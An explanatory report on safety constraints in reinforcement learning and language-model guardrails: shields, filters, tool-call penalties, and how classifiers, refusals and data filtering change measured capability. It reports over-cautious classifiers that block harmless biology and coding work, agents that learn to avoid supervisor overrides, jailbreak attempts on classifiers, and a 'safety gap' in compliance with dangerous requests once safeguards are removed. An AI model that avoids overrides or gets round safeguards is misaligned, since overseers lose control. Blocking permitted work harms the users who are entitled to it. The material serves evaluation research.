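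On the drone, the harder task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and changed the learner's actions least often. Projection tends to push the machine to the edge of the safe region, where even fewer actions may be safe at the next step. Small rounding errors there can also prevent the software from finding a safe action.

The benchmark doesn't show that replacement is best in general. Its mask for continuous actions could represent the safe actions only as a box around a fixed centre, so it sometimes excluded safe actions. The best of Stolz and colleagues' closer-fitting masks did at least as well as random replacement on every task.

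Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues describe another weakness of projection, which they call action aliasing, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). If the car's learner proposes 0.5 or 0.9, projection changes either one to 0.2, so both earn the same reward. The learner gets no sign that 0.5 was closer to being allowed. Capping a robot's commands at a maximum value causes the same problem.

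How much this matters depends on where the engineer puts the projection. If it is part of the environment, the learning algorithm estimates from experience how proposed actions affect reward, and projection only makes the estimate less informative. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates the gradient through the projection, and for proposals beyond the limit, the part of the gradient that points straight at the limit is zero. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same either way. But in their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the policy.

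A penalty in proportion to the correction can restore the missing signal:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert,$$

where $a$ is the proposed action, $\tilde a$ the safe one and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The proposal of 0.9 now costs $0.7\lambda$ and the proposal of 0.5 only $0.3\lambda$, so the learner can tell which way to move. With such corrections, projection inside the policy matched or beat projection in the environment on a range of tasks. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a constant penalty for each changed action raised rewards, for replacement as well as projection.

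### When a price on tools works like a ban

Penalties are riskier when they apply to actions the learner sometimes needs. Developers who train language models to use tools often subtract a little reward for each call, to save time and money. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that if this penalty is strong early in training, the model may stop calling the tool before it has learned when the tool helps.

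Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) measured such an effect in *Translate-R1*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a translation tool up to twice per task. A correct answer earned 1 point. One version had no penalty for calls, and another lost a flat 0.1 points per call. A "gated" version was penalised only if the model had answered correctly in most of its attempts without the tool. The table shows results for multiple-choice questions. Widely used languages include French and Chinese, and less-resourced ones include Hausa and Zulu. Tool use is a percentage of the two-call maximum.

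| Training | Score, widely used languages | Tool use | Score, less-resourced languages | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.3 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 1.4 |
| Free calls | 82.3 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 66.2 |
| Flat penalty | 82.0 | 0.3 | 48.7 | 1.4 |
| Gated penalty | 80.7 | 19.7 | 74.5 | 47.5 |

When calls carried no penalty, the model translated even when it had no need to. With the flat penalty, it almost never translated, even when it couldn't understand the question, and changing the penalty's strength didn't help. Only the gated version learned to tell when translation was needed, though it did slightly worse in the widely used languages. The translator was about 30 times the size of the model that called it, so the tool was unusually valuable here.

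The penalty on calls was too small to explain the collapse. According to *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026), a model gets more reward by answering directly when the tool's gain in accuracy is smaller than the penalty for using it, if wrong answers score zero. In the less-resourced languages, translation raised accuracy by about 27 points. The model with unpenalised calls made 1.3 calls per question, which would have incurred a penalty of 13 points, so translating would still have increased the reward. The penalised model apparently settled on avoiding the tool before it had learned this, perhaps because it hardly used the tool at the start.

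Rewarding a model for using fewer tools only when its answer is correct can still discourage useful tool calls. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way to answer questions about images. Tool use fell from 98% to 2% while accuracy rose, so most of the calls must have been unnecessary. But when Jayarao and colleagues tested a similar rule, tool use in the less-resourced languages collapsed again, which they attribute to lucky guesses. If a model guesses on eight attempts at a question with four options, it has a 90% chance of being right at least once, and one correct guess is enough for the rule to penalize every correct answer that used a translation. If the penalty applied only after six correct answers out of eight, guessing would trigger it just 0.4% of the time.

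*Learning When Not to Act* describes a penalty that depends on the question's difficulty instead. If all the model's attempts at a question succeed, one unnecessary call cuts the reward to 37%. If only two of 16 succeed, it cuts the reward to 92%. The penalty is therefore weak early in training, while the model still gets most answers wrong. A moderate penalty raised accuracy, but a very large one lowered it.

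Penalties aren't the only cause of avoidance. *ParaVT* (2026) reports a video model whose tool calls fell from 2.5 per attempt to none within seven training steps, without any penalty. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), tool use also fell towards zero during ordinary training while accuracy rose, but models that never had the tools ended up less accurate. An action can therefore help a learner improve even if the finished policy hardly uses it, so a mask that looks harmless at the end of training may have hindered learning at the start.

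### When to expect a speed-up

A constraint should speed up learning if an engineer knows the rule in advance, if it removes many actions that an untrained learner would try, and if it still allows at least one good solution. The gain should be largest when rewards are rare or accidents often end practice early. If the learner has to discover the rule, a speed-up is unlikely unless the learner starts from a safe policy with room to experiment, and even then the theoretical guarantee is only that the slowdown will be small.

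Before training, engineers can partly check whether a constraint rules out useful behaviour. If they have records of successful runs by people or an older controller, they can replay them through the shield and look at every move it blocks. Each blocked move is either a dangerous one that happened to cause no harm or a safe one that the learner will never get to try. Records can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has taken. To find out whether the constraint rules one out, engineers need to train a learner without the constraint, in simulation if necessary, well past the point where the constrained learner stops improving.

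## What can a system do once its constraint is removed?

Removing a constraint that applied only after training should reveal the blocked skills at once. If the constraint applied during training, some skills may never have developed, and the system may do worse without it. Researchers have tested this in simulation by training agents with and without a safety limit, then running them with the limit on and off.

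### The same limit in training and in use

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a drone to follow a figure-eight path and gave it a score of up to 250 for staying close to the path. The safety filter limited the drone's speed and tilt and kept it inside an area 5% smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow the path exactly while the filter was on.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by making the other snake crash into it. The shield blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk of a collision in the near future.

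In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) trained a car to drive along a curved road with pedestrians standing on it. Their filter corrected the steering whenever the car was about to come too close to a pedestrian. For CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues had a robot cross a flat area full of obstacles to reach a goal.

| Task and measure | Trained without limit, tested with it | Trained without limit, tested without it | Trained with limit, tested with it | Trained with limit, tested without it |
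|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, score out of 250 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | 913 | 870 | 906 | 698 |
| Car, runs without hitting a pedestrian | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 56% |
| Navigation, runs that reached the goal | not tested | 51.4% | 98.8% | 38.7% |

For agents trained without a limit, the effect of removing it depended on what it had been blocking. The drone's score rose from 200.2 to 222.1 because it could fly the whole path, including the part outside the permitted area. The snake and the car did slightly worse without their shields, because the shields had mostly been preventing mistakes. An active limit therefore hides ability only where it conflicts with the task, and makes the agent look better than it is where it helps with the task.

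Agents trained with the limit did about as well as those trained without it, or better, while the limit was on. Once it was off, they did much worse in all four tasks. In Snake and driving, testing with the shield on would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of agent, although they had learned quite different things.

The learning curves were misleading in the same way. Shielded snakes earned more reward throughout training, and the filtered car earned 28% more than the unfiltered one. But some of that apparent speed-up came from the shield's skill, which the agent did not learn.

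The car trained with the filter had still learned something about pedestrians. Without the filter, it hit one in 44% of its runs, compared with 99.5% for a third car that had trained on an empty road and 8.5% for the car that had trained with pedestrians but no filter. When Ferlez and colleagues shifted the pedestrians slightly from their usual positions, the rate rose to 60% for the car trained with the filter and 34% for the one trained with pedestrians but no filter. They trained only one car of each kind, so the exact gaps may be partly due to chance.

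### What a filter hides from the learner

Könighofer and colleagues point out that a learner may treat a blocked action as safe because it has no bad consequences. They tried to correct this with "informed" shields, which subtracted 100 points for every blocked action. Snakes trained this way won between 741 and 776 games without a shield, more than the 698 of the ordinary shielded snake but still well below 870. They may have fallen short because the penalty fell on moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, not on the move that directly caused it.

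A filter also keeps the learner out of dangerous situations, so the learner gets no practice escaping them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studied both problems with three simulated robots that had to cross paths among four obstacles. The robots were trained with a barrier filter and SAC, a standard learning algorithm. With the filter removed, they had a collision in 98.3% of episodes but reached their goals every time.

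The robots had therefore kept the skill that the task was meant to teach, but they lacked caution because the filter had always supplied it. A single score that combined goals and collisions would have hidden this. Removing a filter is worse when it leaves a fully capable but careless agent than when it leaves one that simply stops working.

The learning algorithm also affects how safely a system behaves once its constraint is removed. SAC estimates the value of actions that the robot proposed but never carried out, and it can overrate the unsafe ones because the filter corrected them. Gadipudi and colleagues also tried an algorithm that learns only from the actions the filter let through. Its robots collided in 8% of episodes once the filter was off. With 16 robots instead of three, though, both algorithms led to a collision in every episode, because neither had been trained on such crowded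 situations.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what common algorithms eventually learn when a supervisor overrides their actions. Some ignore the overrides completely. Others learn to avoid overrides that lower their reward, and may take extra steps to do so. Two agents with the same task and filter but different algorithms can therefore behave quite differently once the filter is removed.

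### Training an agent to work without its filter

The policy underneath a filter does not inherit the filter's guarantee, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes, so the simplest solution is to leave the filter on. But a filter may be too slow or need information that the machine lacks in the field, so several groups have tried to train the policy to act safely without one.

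Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this with a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. The drone in the first table had a very weak penalty. Stronger ones changed the result completely:

| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 10, the average score no longer depended on the filter, although scores varied much more between flights without it. An engineer who looked only at filtered scores would have picked a weight of 1, which produced a drone that could barely follow the path without the filter. Even the drones with strong penalties sometimes broke the safety limits when the filter was off, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it.

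In the navigation task, robots trained with CBF-RL's combination of filter and safety reward succeeded in 99.0% of runs with the filter and 92.7% without it, compared with 38.7% for robots trained with the filter alone. The ability to succeed without the filter seems to come mostly from the reward, since robots that trained with the reward and never had a filter succeeded in 91.9% of runs. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robots' motion, the combination had a clearer advantage over the reward alone, with 91.7% success against 87.6%. The real humanoid robot, which ran without the filter, steered around obstacles even when its operator told it to walk into them. It also climbed 30 cm steps, while a robot trained without the method stumbled on them.

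CBF-RL worked less well with several robots. Gadipudi and colleagues found that teams of three robots trained with it collided in 23% to 67% of episodes when the robots had momentum, as real robots do. With four obstacles, only about 12% of these robots reached their goals. The reward discourages a robot from approaching anything, but every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something.

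Their own solution fills the gap in the robots' experience. The software generates situations in which robots are about to collide, computes how the filter would respond, and trains the policy to imitate that response, so no robot has to get into danger. When this was combined with the algorithm that learns only from permitted actions, the robots had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a filter, as long as each robot sensed only its immediate surroundings. Real drones reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

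Imitation is never perfect, but Gadipudi and colleagues proved that small errors don't add up over time. With $h$ again as the distance to danger, suppose an unfiltered policy misses the barrier condition $h_{t+1} \ge \rho h_t$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then

$$h_{t+1} \ge \rho h_t - \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_t \ge \rho^t h_0 - \varepsilon(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots) \ge -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

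for any robot that starts in the safe region. With $\rho = 0.9$ and errors of up to 1 cm per step, the robot never goes more than 10 cm past the boundary, however long it runs. An engineer can therefore draw the boundary with a little over 10 cm to spare. This proof applies to robots that can change speed instantly. For robots with momentum, an extra error from the discrete time steps can use up most of the margin, so the evidence there comes from the tests.

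### Removing the shield while learning continues

In the experiments described so far, the constraint was removed after training ended. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) removed a shield partway through training and let the agents keep learning. The agents had to solve six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps, without seeing their full situation. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one safety violation per episode. The shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes, then was either switched off at once or phased out by gradually lowering its probability of acting from one to zero.

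| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agents committed many violations when the shield was suddenly switched off, which shows how much they had relied on it. Carr and colleagues proposed phasing out the shield so that agents would experience the consequences of unsafe actions a few at a time, and this nearly eliminated violations.

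Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, agents committed half as many violations as agents that had never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. One likely reason is the extra 4,000 episodes of practice. Another is that rewards were much rarer in these tasks. In one task, an agent that moved at random reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In another, unshielded agents learned to stay in a safe corner and never set out for the goal. Early training with a shield let agents experience success, which they could build on after the shield was removed.

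Other researchers widen a learner's options in stages purely to speed up training. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) describes agents that start with a severely restricted set of actions and get larger sets later. Each larger set contains the smaller one, so the earlier experience remains valid. In *Mix&Match* (2018), agents with only nine actions learned faster than agents with a large set but ended up with lower scores. An agent that could shift from the small set to the large one made the full switch early in training, so the small set was useful only at the beginning. *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) uses masks to release 504 actions in four stages, starting the next stage when progress levels off or a time limit runs out.

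### A robot arm outside its practice area

In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) measured how far a skill extends beyond the space where an agent learned it. A simulated robot arm had to touch a target without hitting itself. The targets appeared in one of four workspaces: a 30 cm cube in front of the arm, the whole area in front of it, everything above the table, or everywhere the arm could reach.

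Smaller workspaces made learning faster. The arm reached 100% success after 1.5 million steps in the cube, but needed 10 million to reach 99% in the front area. The table shows how the trained agents performed when Weihing and Eivazi tested them in the full workspace. The figures are averages over five training runs, each tested in 4,096 situations.

| Trained in | Success in own workspace | Success in full workspace | Self-collisions in full workspace |
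|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 100% | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Front | 99.3% | 64.5% | 18.6% |
| Above the table | 98.8% | 94.5% | 2.4% |
| Full | 98.9% | 98.9% | 1.0% |

The agent trained in the cube succeeded only 13.9% of the time even in the front area. Agents trained in the full workspace, however, did as well in the smaller workspaces as agents trained there.

A system that seems unrestricted may still have restrictions that nobody thought to list. The agent trained in the full workspace, for example, had always started with its arm in a limited range of joint positions. When Weihing and Eivazi let it start from any position, its success rate fell from 98.9% to 60.1%. An agent trained with all starting positions reached 95.9%.

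These workspaces determined where the arm practised rather than which movements it could make, and they were not safety limits. But a robot that trains inside a safety fence would have the same gap in its experience.

### Why a low score after removal is not a ceiling

The same algorithm reached 98.9% when it trained in the full workspace, so the 64.5% reflected a lack of practice there. Someone who saw only the lower score might wrongly conclude that the full workspace was too hard for this arm. Weihing and Eivazi did not go on to train the front-area agent in the full workspace, so how quickly it would have caught up is unknown. They do cite an earlier project that could not train an arm directly in a large workspace but succeeded by widening the workspace in four stages. Skills learned in a small space can evidently serve as a starting point for learning in a larger one.

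Testing a system immediately after its constraint is removed measures what it learned under the constraint. The test can show that the system has a skill, but failing it doesn't show that the system couldn't soon learn the skill. To find out how much more training the skill would take, evaluators can keep training the system without the constraint and compare how much experience it needs with how much a new learner needs. If it needs only a tenth as much, it had already learned most of the skill, whereas if it needs just as much, the constraint had kept it from learning. The right test also depends on who might remove the constraint, because someone who steals the system's weights can retrain it, but a user who gets around a filter for one conversation can't.

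### From small agents to language models

These agents learned everything they could do through practice. A language model may have been trained on detailed accounts of actions it was never allowed to take, so its lack of practice is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill to take them.

The experiments probably carry over fairly well to safeguards that act only during use. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes runtime shields for language models that work regardless of how the underlying system was trained. The closest comparison is the drone that trained without a filter and flew better once the filter was off. A language model should likewise regain any skill the shield was blocking as soon as the shield is removed, and tests with safeguards on and off can measure the difference.

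Limits during training are harder to judge because there seems to be no controlled experiment that trained a language model under such a limit and then lifted it. Removing dangerous texts from the training data resembles restricting the arm to a small workspace, except that a model may learn some of the missing content from related material. Another case is a coding agent that learns by trial and error while a permission check blocks every attempt to delete important files. If it learns as the robots did with SAC, it could become very good at finishing tasks without learning to leave those files alone. Its success rate would be very high with the check on and might stay as high with it off, so an evaluator would also have to count the deleted files.

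## How much do guardrails lower a language model's measured capability?

Outsiders can rarely test a language model both with and without its safeguards, because developers usually release only the guarded version. In June 2026, however, the AI company Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested them, the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Any difference in their test scores beyond what chance would explain is therefore due to the safeguards.

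### How Fable's classifiers work

Fable's extra classifiers look for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers in order to copy its abilities. The check for cyber misuse has two stages:

1. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the two verdicts together decide whether to block it.

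What happens to a blocked request depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which was the company's next most capable model at the time, and the app tells the user about the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal and a reason for it, unless they have set up a fallback. Two testers can therefore put the same question to Fable and get an answer from Opus in one case and no answer in the other. (Anthropic initially limited help with frontier AI development without telling users, but switched to a visible fallback within 48 hours, as *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts.)

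Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and it acknowledges that they also catch harmless requests.

### Hacking tests with the classifiers on and off

Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests that Anthropic ran in a mode that blocked flagged requests without passing them to Opus. Anthropic did not try to get around the classifiers in these tests, so the results show what happens when someone asks openly. The classifiers also seem hard to evade. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works for most or all hacking tasks, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one.

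Mythos 5's results with the safeguards off show how much skill the classifiers were hiding. In one test, the model has to turn known crashes in Firefox 147 into a working attack that copies a secret file. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

Another test, ExploitBench, covers 41 weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 points per weakness, for stages that range from causing a crash to running any code the attacker wants. Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points and Opus 4.8 earned 40%. When Anthropic checked Fable's classifiers on this test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

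Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable with the fallback on, explaining that the classifiers fire so consistently on these tests that Fable's results are nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The same weights would therefore score about 88% on the Firefox test without classifiers, about 9% with the fallback, and presumably zero if the classifiers simply blocked requests.

In other areas, Fable and Mythos are much closer. The table combines Anthropic's hacking results with its scores for general computer work, which R&D World (2026) collected.

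| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software repairs | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working on a command line | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known security flaws | 83.8% | not published | 78.1% |
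| ExploitBench | Attacking V8 | 78% | not published | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Attacking Firefox | 88.4% | not published | 8.8% |

On SWE-bench Pro, Fable scored almost 11 points more than Opus and only 0.3 less than Mythos, so the classifiers can't have interfered much.

### What determines the size of the loss

A classifier leaves the answers to unflagged questions alone. With a fallback, the loss in the overall score is therefore

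$$\text{loss} = f\,(M - B),$$

where $f$ is the share of questions that the classifier flags, $M$ is the main model's score on those questions and $B$ is the fallback model's score on them. If the system simply blocks flagged questions, $B$ is zero.

The loss can be small even if the classifier flags everything, as long as the fallback model is nearly as good as the main one. Switching completely from Mythos to Opus lowers the score by 5.7 points on CyberGym, compared with 79.6 on the Firefox test. If an evaluator got 78% for Fable on CyberGym, the classifiers would have stopped Fable nearly every time and the 78% would be Opus's score, but the evaluator might conclude that the classifiers barely affect hacking.

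Terminal-Bench is the only test in the table for which Anthropic reported both Fable's score and its fallback rate. In 20.9% of runs, a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Fable scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos, so the formula gives an average loss of about 18 points in the affected runs. That loss is surprisingly large, because Opus scored only 5.3 points lower than Mythos on the full benchmark. The classifiers may have fired mostly on tasks that are especially hard for Opus, or Opus may do worse when it takes over partway through. With a few hundred runs per model, chance could also have moved each score by a point or two.

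The gap remained in the next version. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) reports that Anthropic's own comparison shows a 5.1-point difference between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. According to paddo, the difference arose because cyber safeguards activated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The equal performance is almost guaranteed because the two models share weights. The 95% figure reflects what Anthropic's early users asked about, and it averages over very different people. Someone who uses Fable to edit letters may never trigger a classifier, while a security researcher may trigger one every day. A benchmark can be just as unrepresentative, since the fallback rate on Terminal-Bench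 was more than four times the rate for sessions.

### One name, several sets of safeguards

Because classifiers are separate from the model, a developer can change them at any time, which can change a score even though the model stays the same. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to another model, by then the newer Opus 5.

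A biology exam in June would therefore have measured almost only Opus 4.8. The same exam in late August would have measured a mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 5, in proportions that depended on how many questions were about viruses or poisons. Both results would have been labelled Claude Fable 5, so a higher score in August would not be evidence that Fable had learned any biology.

The cybersecurity rules also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, which came out in September, states that Fable 5.1 may search source code for security flaws, but its safeguards otherwise block the same risky exchanges as before. On a test that combines finding flaws with exploiting them, the safeguards would now let Fable do part of the work and block the rest. The total score would be hard to interpret without separate scores for the two parts.

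Safeguards also differ between versions of Mythos. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it lifted the cyber safeguards for its security partners. It planned a separate version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A hacking score from the biologists' version would be as misleading as one from Fable.

In November, Anthropic again presented a single underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos still has safeguards, so even its scores may understate what the model can do.

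### Trained refusals and the safety gap

Comparing Fable with Mythos can't measure the effect of one safeguard, trained refusals, because the two share weights and any trained tendency to refuse is present in both. Anthropic also used an earlier helpful-only version of the model for some of its biology and chemistry tests. It expected this version to be about as capable as the final Mythos 5 in the areas that matter for risk, but did not compare the two directly.

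Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the effect of refusals in models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and wanted to know how much useful help a model would give someone who made a dangerous request. A direct test would need a collection of such requests with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. They therefore estimated what they call *effective dangerous capability* from two safer measurements:

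$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}.$$

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it with 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An automated grader classified each response as compliance or refusal, which did not require checking whether the answers were right.

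The software measures accuracy on a separate set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. It checks how likely the model is to begin its answer with A, B, C or D and counts the most likely letter, without waiting for a written answer, so a model's tendency to refuse doesn't lower its accuracy.

The *safety gap* is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as its developer released it and the same model without its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it in five Llama 3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and in five smaller Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba.

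The Llama models' accuracy in biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically less than 5% to as much as 95%. The next table applies these round figures to the smallest and largest models to show how the measure works.

| Model | Accuracy | With safeguards (5% compliance) | Without safeguards (95% compliance) | Safety gap |
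|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Largest | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The gap widens because larger models contain more knowledge, while their refusals keep the guarded score near zero. Someone who tested only the released versions would see almost no difference between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. The Qwen models followed the same pattern. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters was an exception, complying with far more requests than the others even with its safeguards on.

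The measure probably understates how quickly the gap grows. A model that answered every four-option question at random would score about 25%. Correcting for guesses lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%. With this correction, the gap doubles from the smallest model to the largest instead of growing by about half.

The measure may also exaggerate the danger at every model size. It relies on a model being as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions about the same field, and Dombrowski and colleagues caution that it may be less accurate. Choosing the right answer from four options is also much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. One of the two methods the researchers used to remove the safeguards made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions noticeably worse, which the multiple-choice scores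 did not show.

The study covers only two model families, both from 2024 and with fairly simple safeguards. Anthropic's Firefox result is a more recent sign that the gap can be very large in a strong model. It also measures completed attacks instead of test answers, although its safeguard was a classifier rather than a trained refusal.

Trained refusals and classifiers can affect ordinary exams differently. The models in the FAR.AI study rarely refused the harmless multiple-choice questions, so refusals would barely have lowered their scores on a normal exam. Fable's first biology classifier covered almost the whole subject, including lessons and lab results, so it would have sent most of a harmless biology exam to Opus.

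### Hiding a skill or leaving it out

Classifiers and refusals hide a skill that the model still has. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the skill itself before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%; its predecessor scored 33%.

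This 9.5-point drop reflects a change in the model itself, so switching off a filter would not restore the lost skill. People who download the weights and run them on their own computers get the model that scores 81%. By contrast, anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have a model that can attack Firefox in 88% of attempts.

The 81% is still a lower bound, since better prompting or tools might raise it. Further training on the missing material might also raise it, but that would teach the model something new.

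Removing the material had a fairly small effect. Without the cut, the new model would have led its predecessor by 57.5 points, and the cut reduced that lead by about a sixth. This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skills, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The model may also have learned about hacking earlier. It has the same base as the previous model, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If Moonshot removed the material only from that later stage, the new model still has whatever the base had already learned.

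Fable's classifiers cut the measured hacking score to zero without reducing the model's skill. Moonshot's data filter lowered the score by only about a tenth, but it probably lowered the skill by a similar amount. A developer that publishes its weights, as Moonshot does, can't count on classifiers, because users can run the model without them. The filter's small reduction was therefore more useful to Moonshot than a larger one that users could undo.

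### How an average hides a blocked subject

Guardrails can leave a model's average score almost unchanged while making its score in one subject meaningless. Suppose a model takes 20 tests and gets 90% on each of the 19 that never trigger a classifier. The other is the Firefox test, where the model gets 88.4% without classifiers, for an average of 89.9%. With classifiers and a fallback to Opus 4.8, the Firefox score drops to 8.8% and the average to 85.9%.

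The guarded model does as well as the unguarded one on 19 of the 20 tests, and its score on the remaining test came from a different model. The two averages alone therefore give the false impression that the guarded model is slightly worse at everything.

Benchmarks on subjects that aren't obviously dangerous can have the same problem. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, which is among the activities that Fable 5's cyber classifiers block. Anthropic published scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5, depending on how many sessions the model had, but no separate score for Fable. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes refusals or rerouting in every independent test it covers.

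Leaving out a blocked test is more honest than reporting another model's score as Fable's, but it makes the average too high rather than too low. If the evaluators in the example drop the Firefox test for the guarded model only, its average rises to 90%, slightly above the 89.9% of the same model without classifiers.

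## Can an evaluator tell a blocked answer from a failed one?

A blocked answer and a wrong one often look identical in a table of results. By default, Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, marks a refusal like any other reply. According to *Fallbacks*, part of Inspect's documentation, the refusal then typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. Evaluators who spot the refusal still have to decide how to count it.

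### Three ways to count a blocked question

Suppose a test has 70 general questions and 30 biology questions. Without safeguards, a model gets 63 of the general questions and 18 of the biology questions right, for a score of 81%. A classifier then blocks all the biology questions, and a fallback model answers 12 of them correctly.

| How the evaluator counts blocked questions | Score |
|---|---|
| As failures | 63% |
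| By the fallback model's answers | 75% |
| Not at all | 90% |

The first score measures what a user without a fallback receives. It understates the model's knowledge, because the model could have answered 18 more questions. The second score measures what a user with a fallback receives, so it includes the fallback model's answers as well as the main model's. It is too low here as a measure of the main model's skill, but it would be too high if the fallback were better at biology.

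Leaving out the blocked questions changes the mix of the test. The 90% covers only general questions, and it is too high for the whole test because biology was the model's weak subject. If biology had been its strong subject, 90% would have been too low. Leaving out even a few tasks can reverse a comparison. The software company Tessl compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks and found Fable ahead, 92.9 points to 92.0. It left out another 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus finished. If those count as zeros for Fable, its average drops to 90.3, and Opus wins if it averaged more than about 32 points on those 26.

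### How far off can the score be?

An evaluator can't recover the 81% from the other scores, but can work out a range for it. Let $r$ be the share of questions that the classifier blocks, and $a$ the share of all questions that the main model answers correctly despite the classifier. Without the classifier, the model would get the same questions right, plus somewhere between none and all of the blocked ones. Its unblocked score $M$ therefore satisfies

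$$a \le M \le a + r.$$

In the example, that is a range of 63% to 93%. If the evaluator knows only the score with fallback, $F$, the range is twice as wide, because the fallback may have got all or none of the blocked questions right:

$$F - r \le M \le F + r.$$

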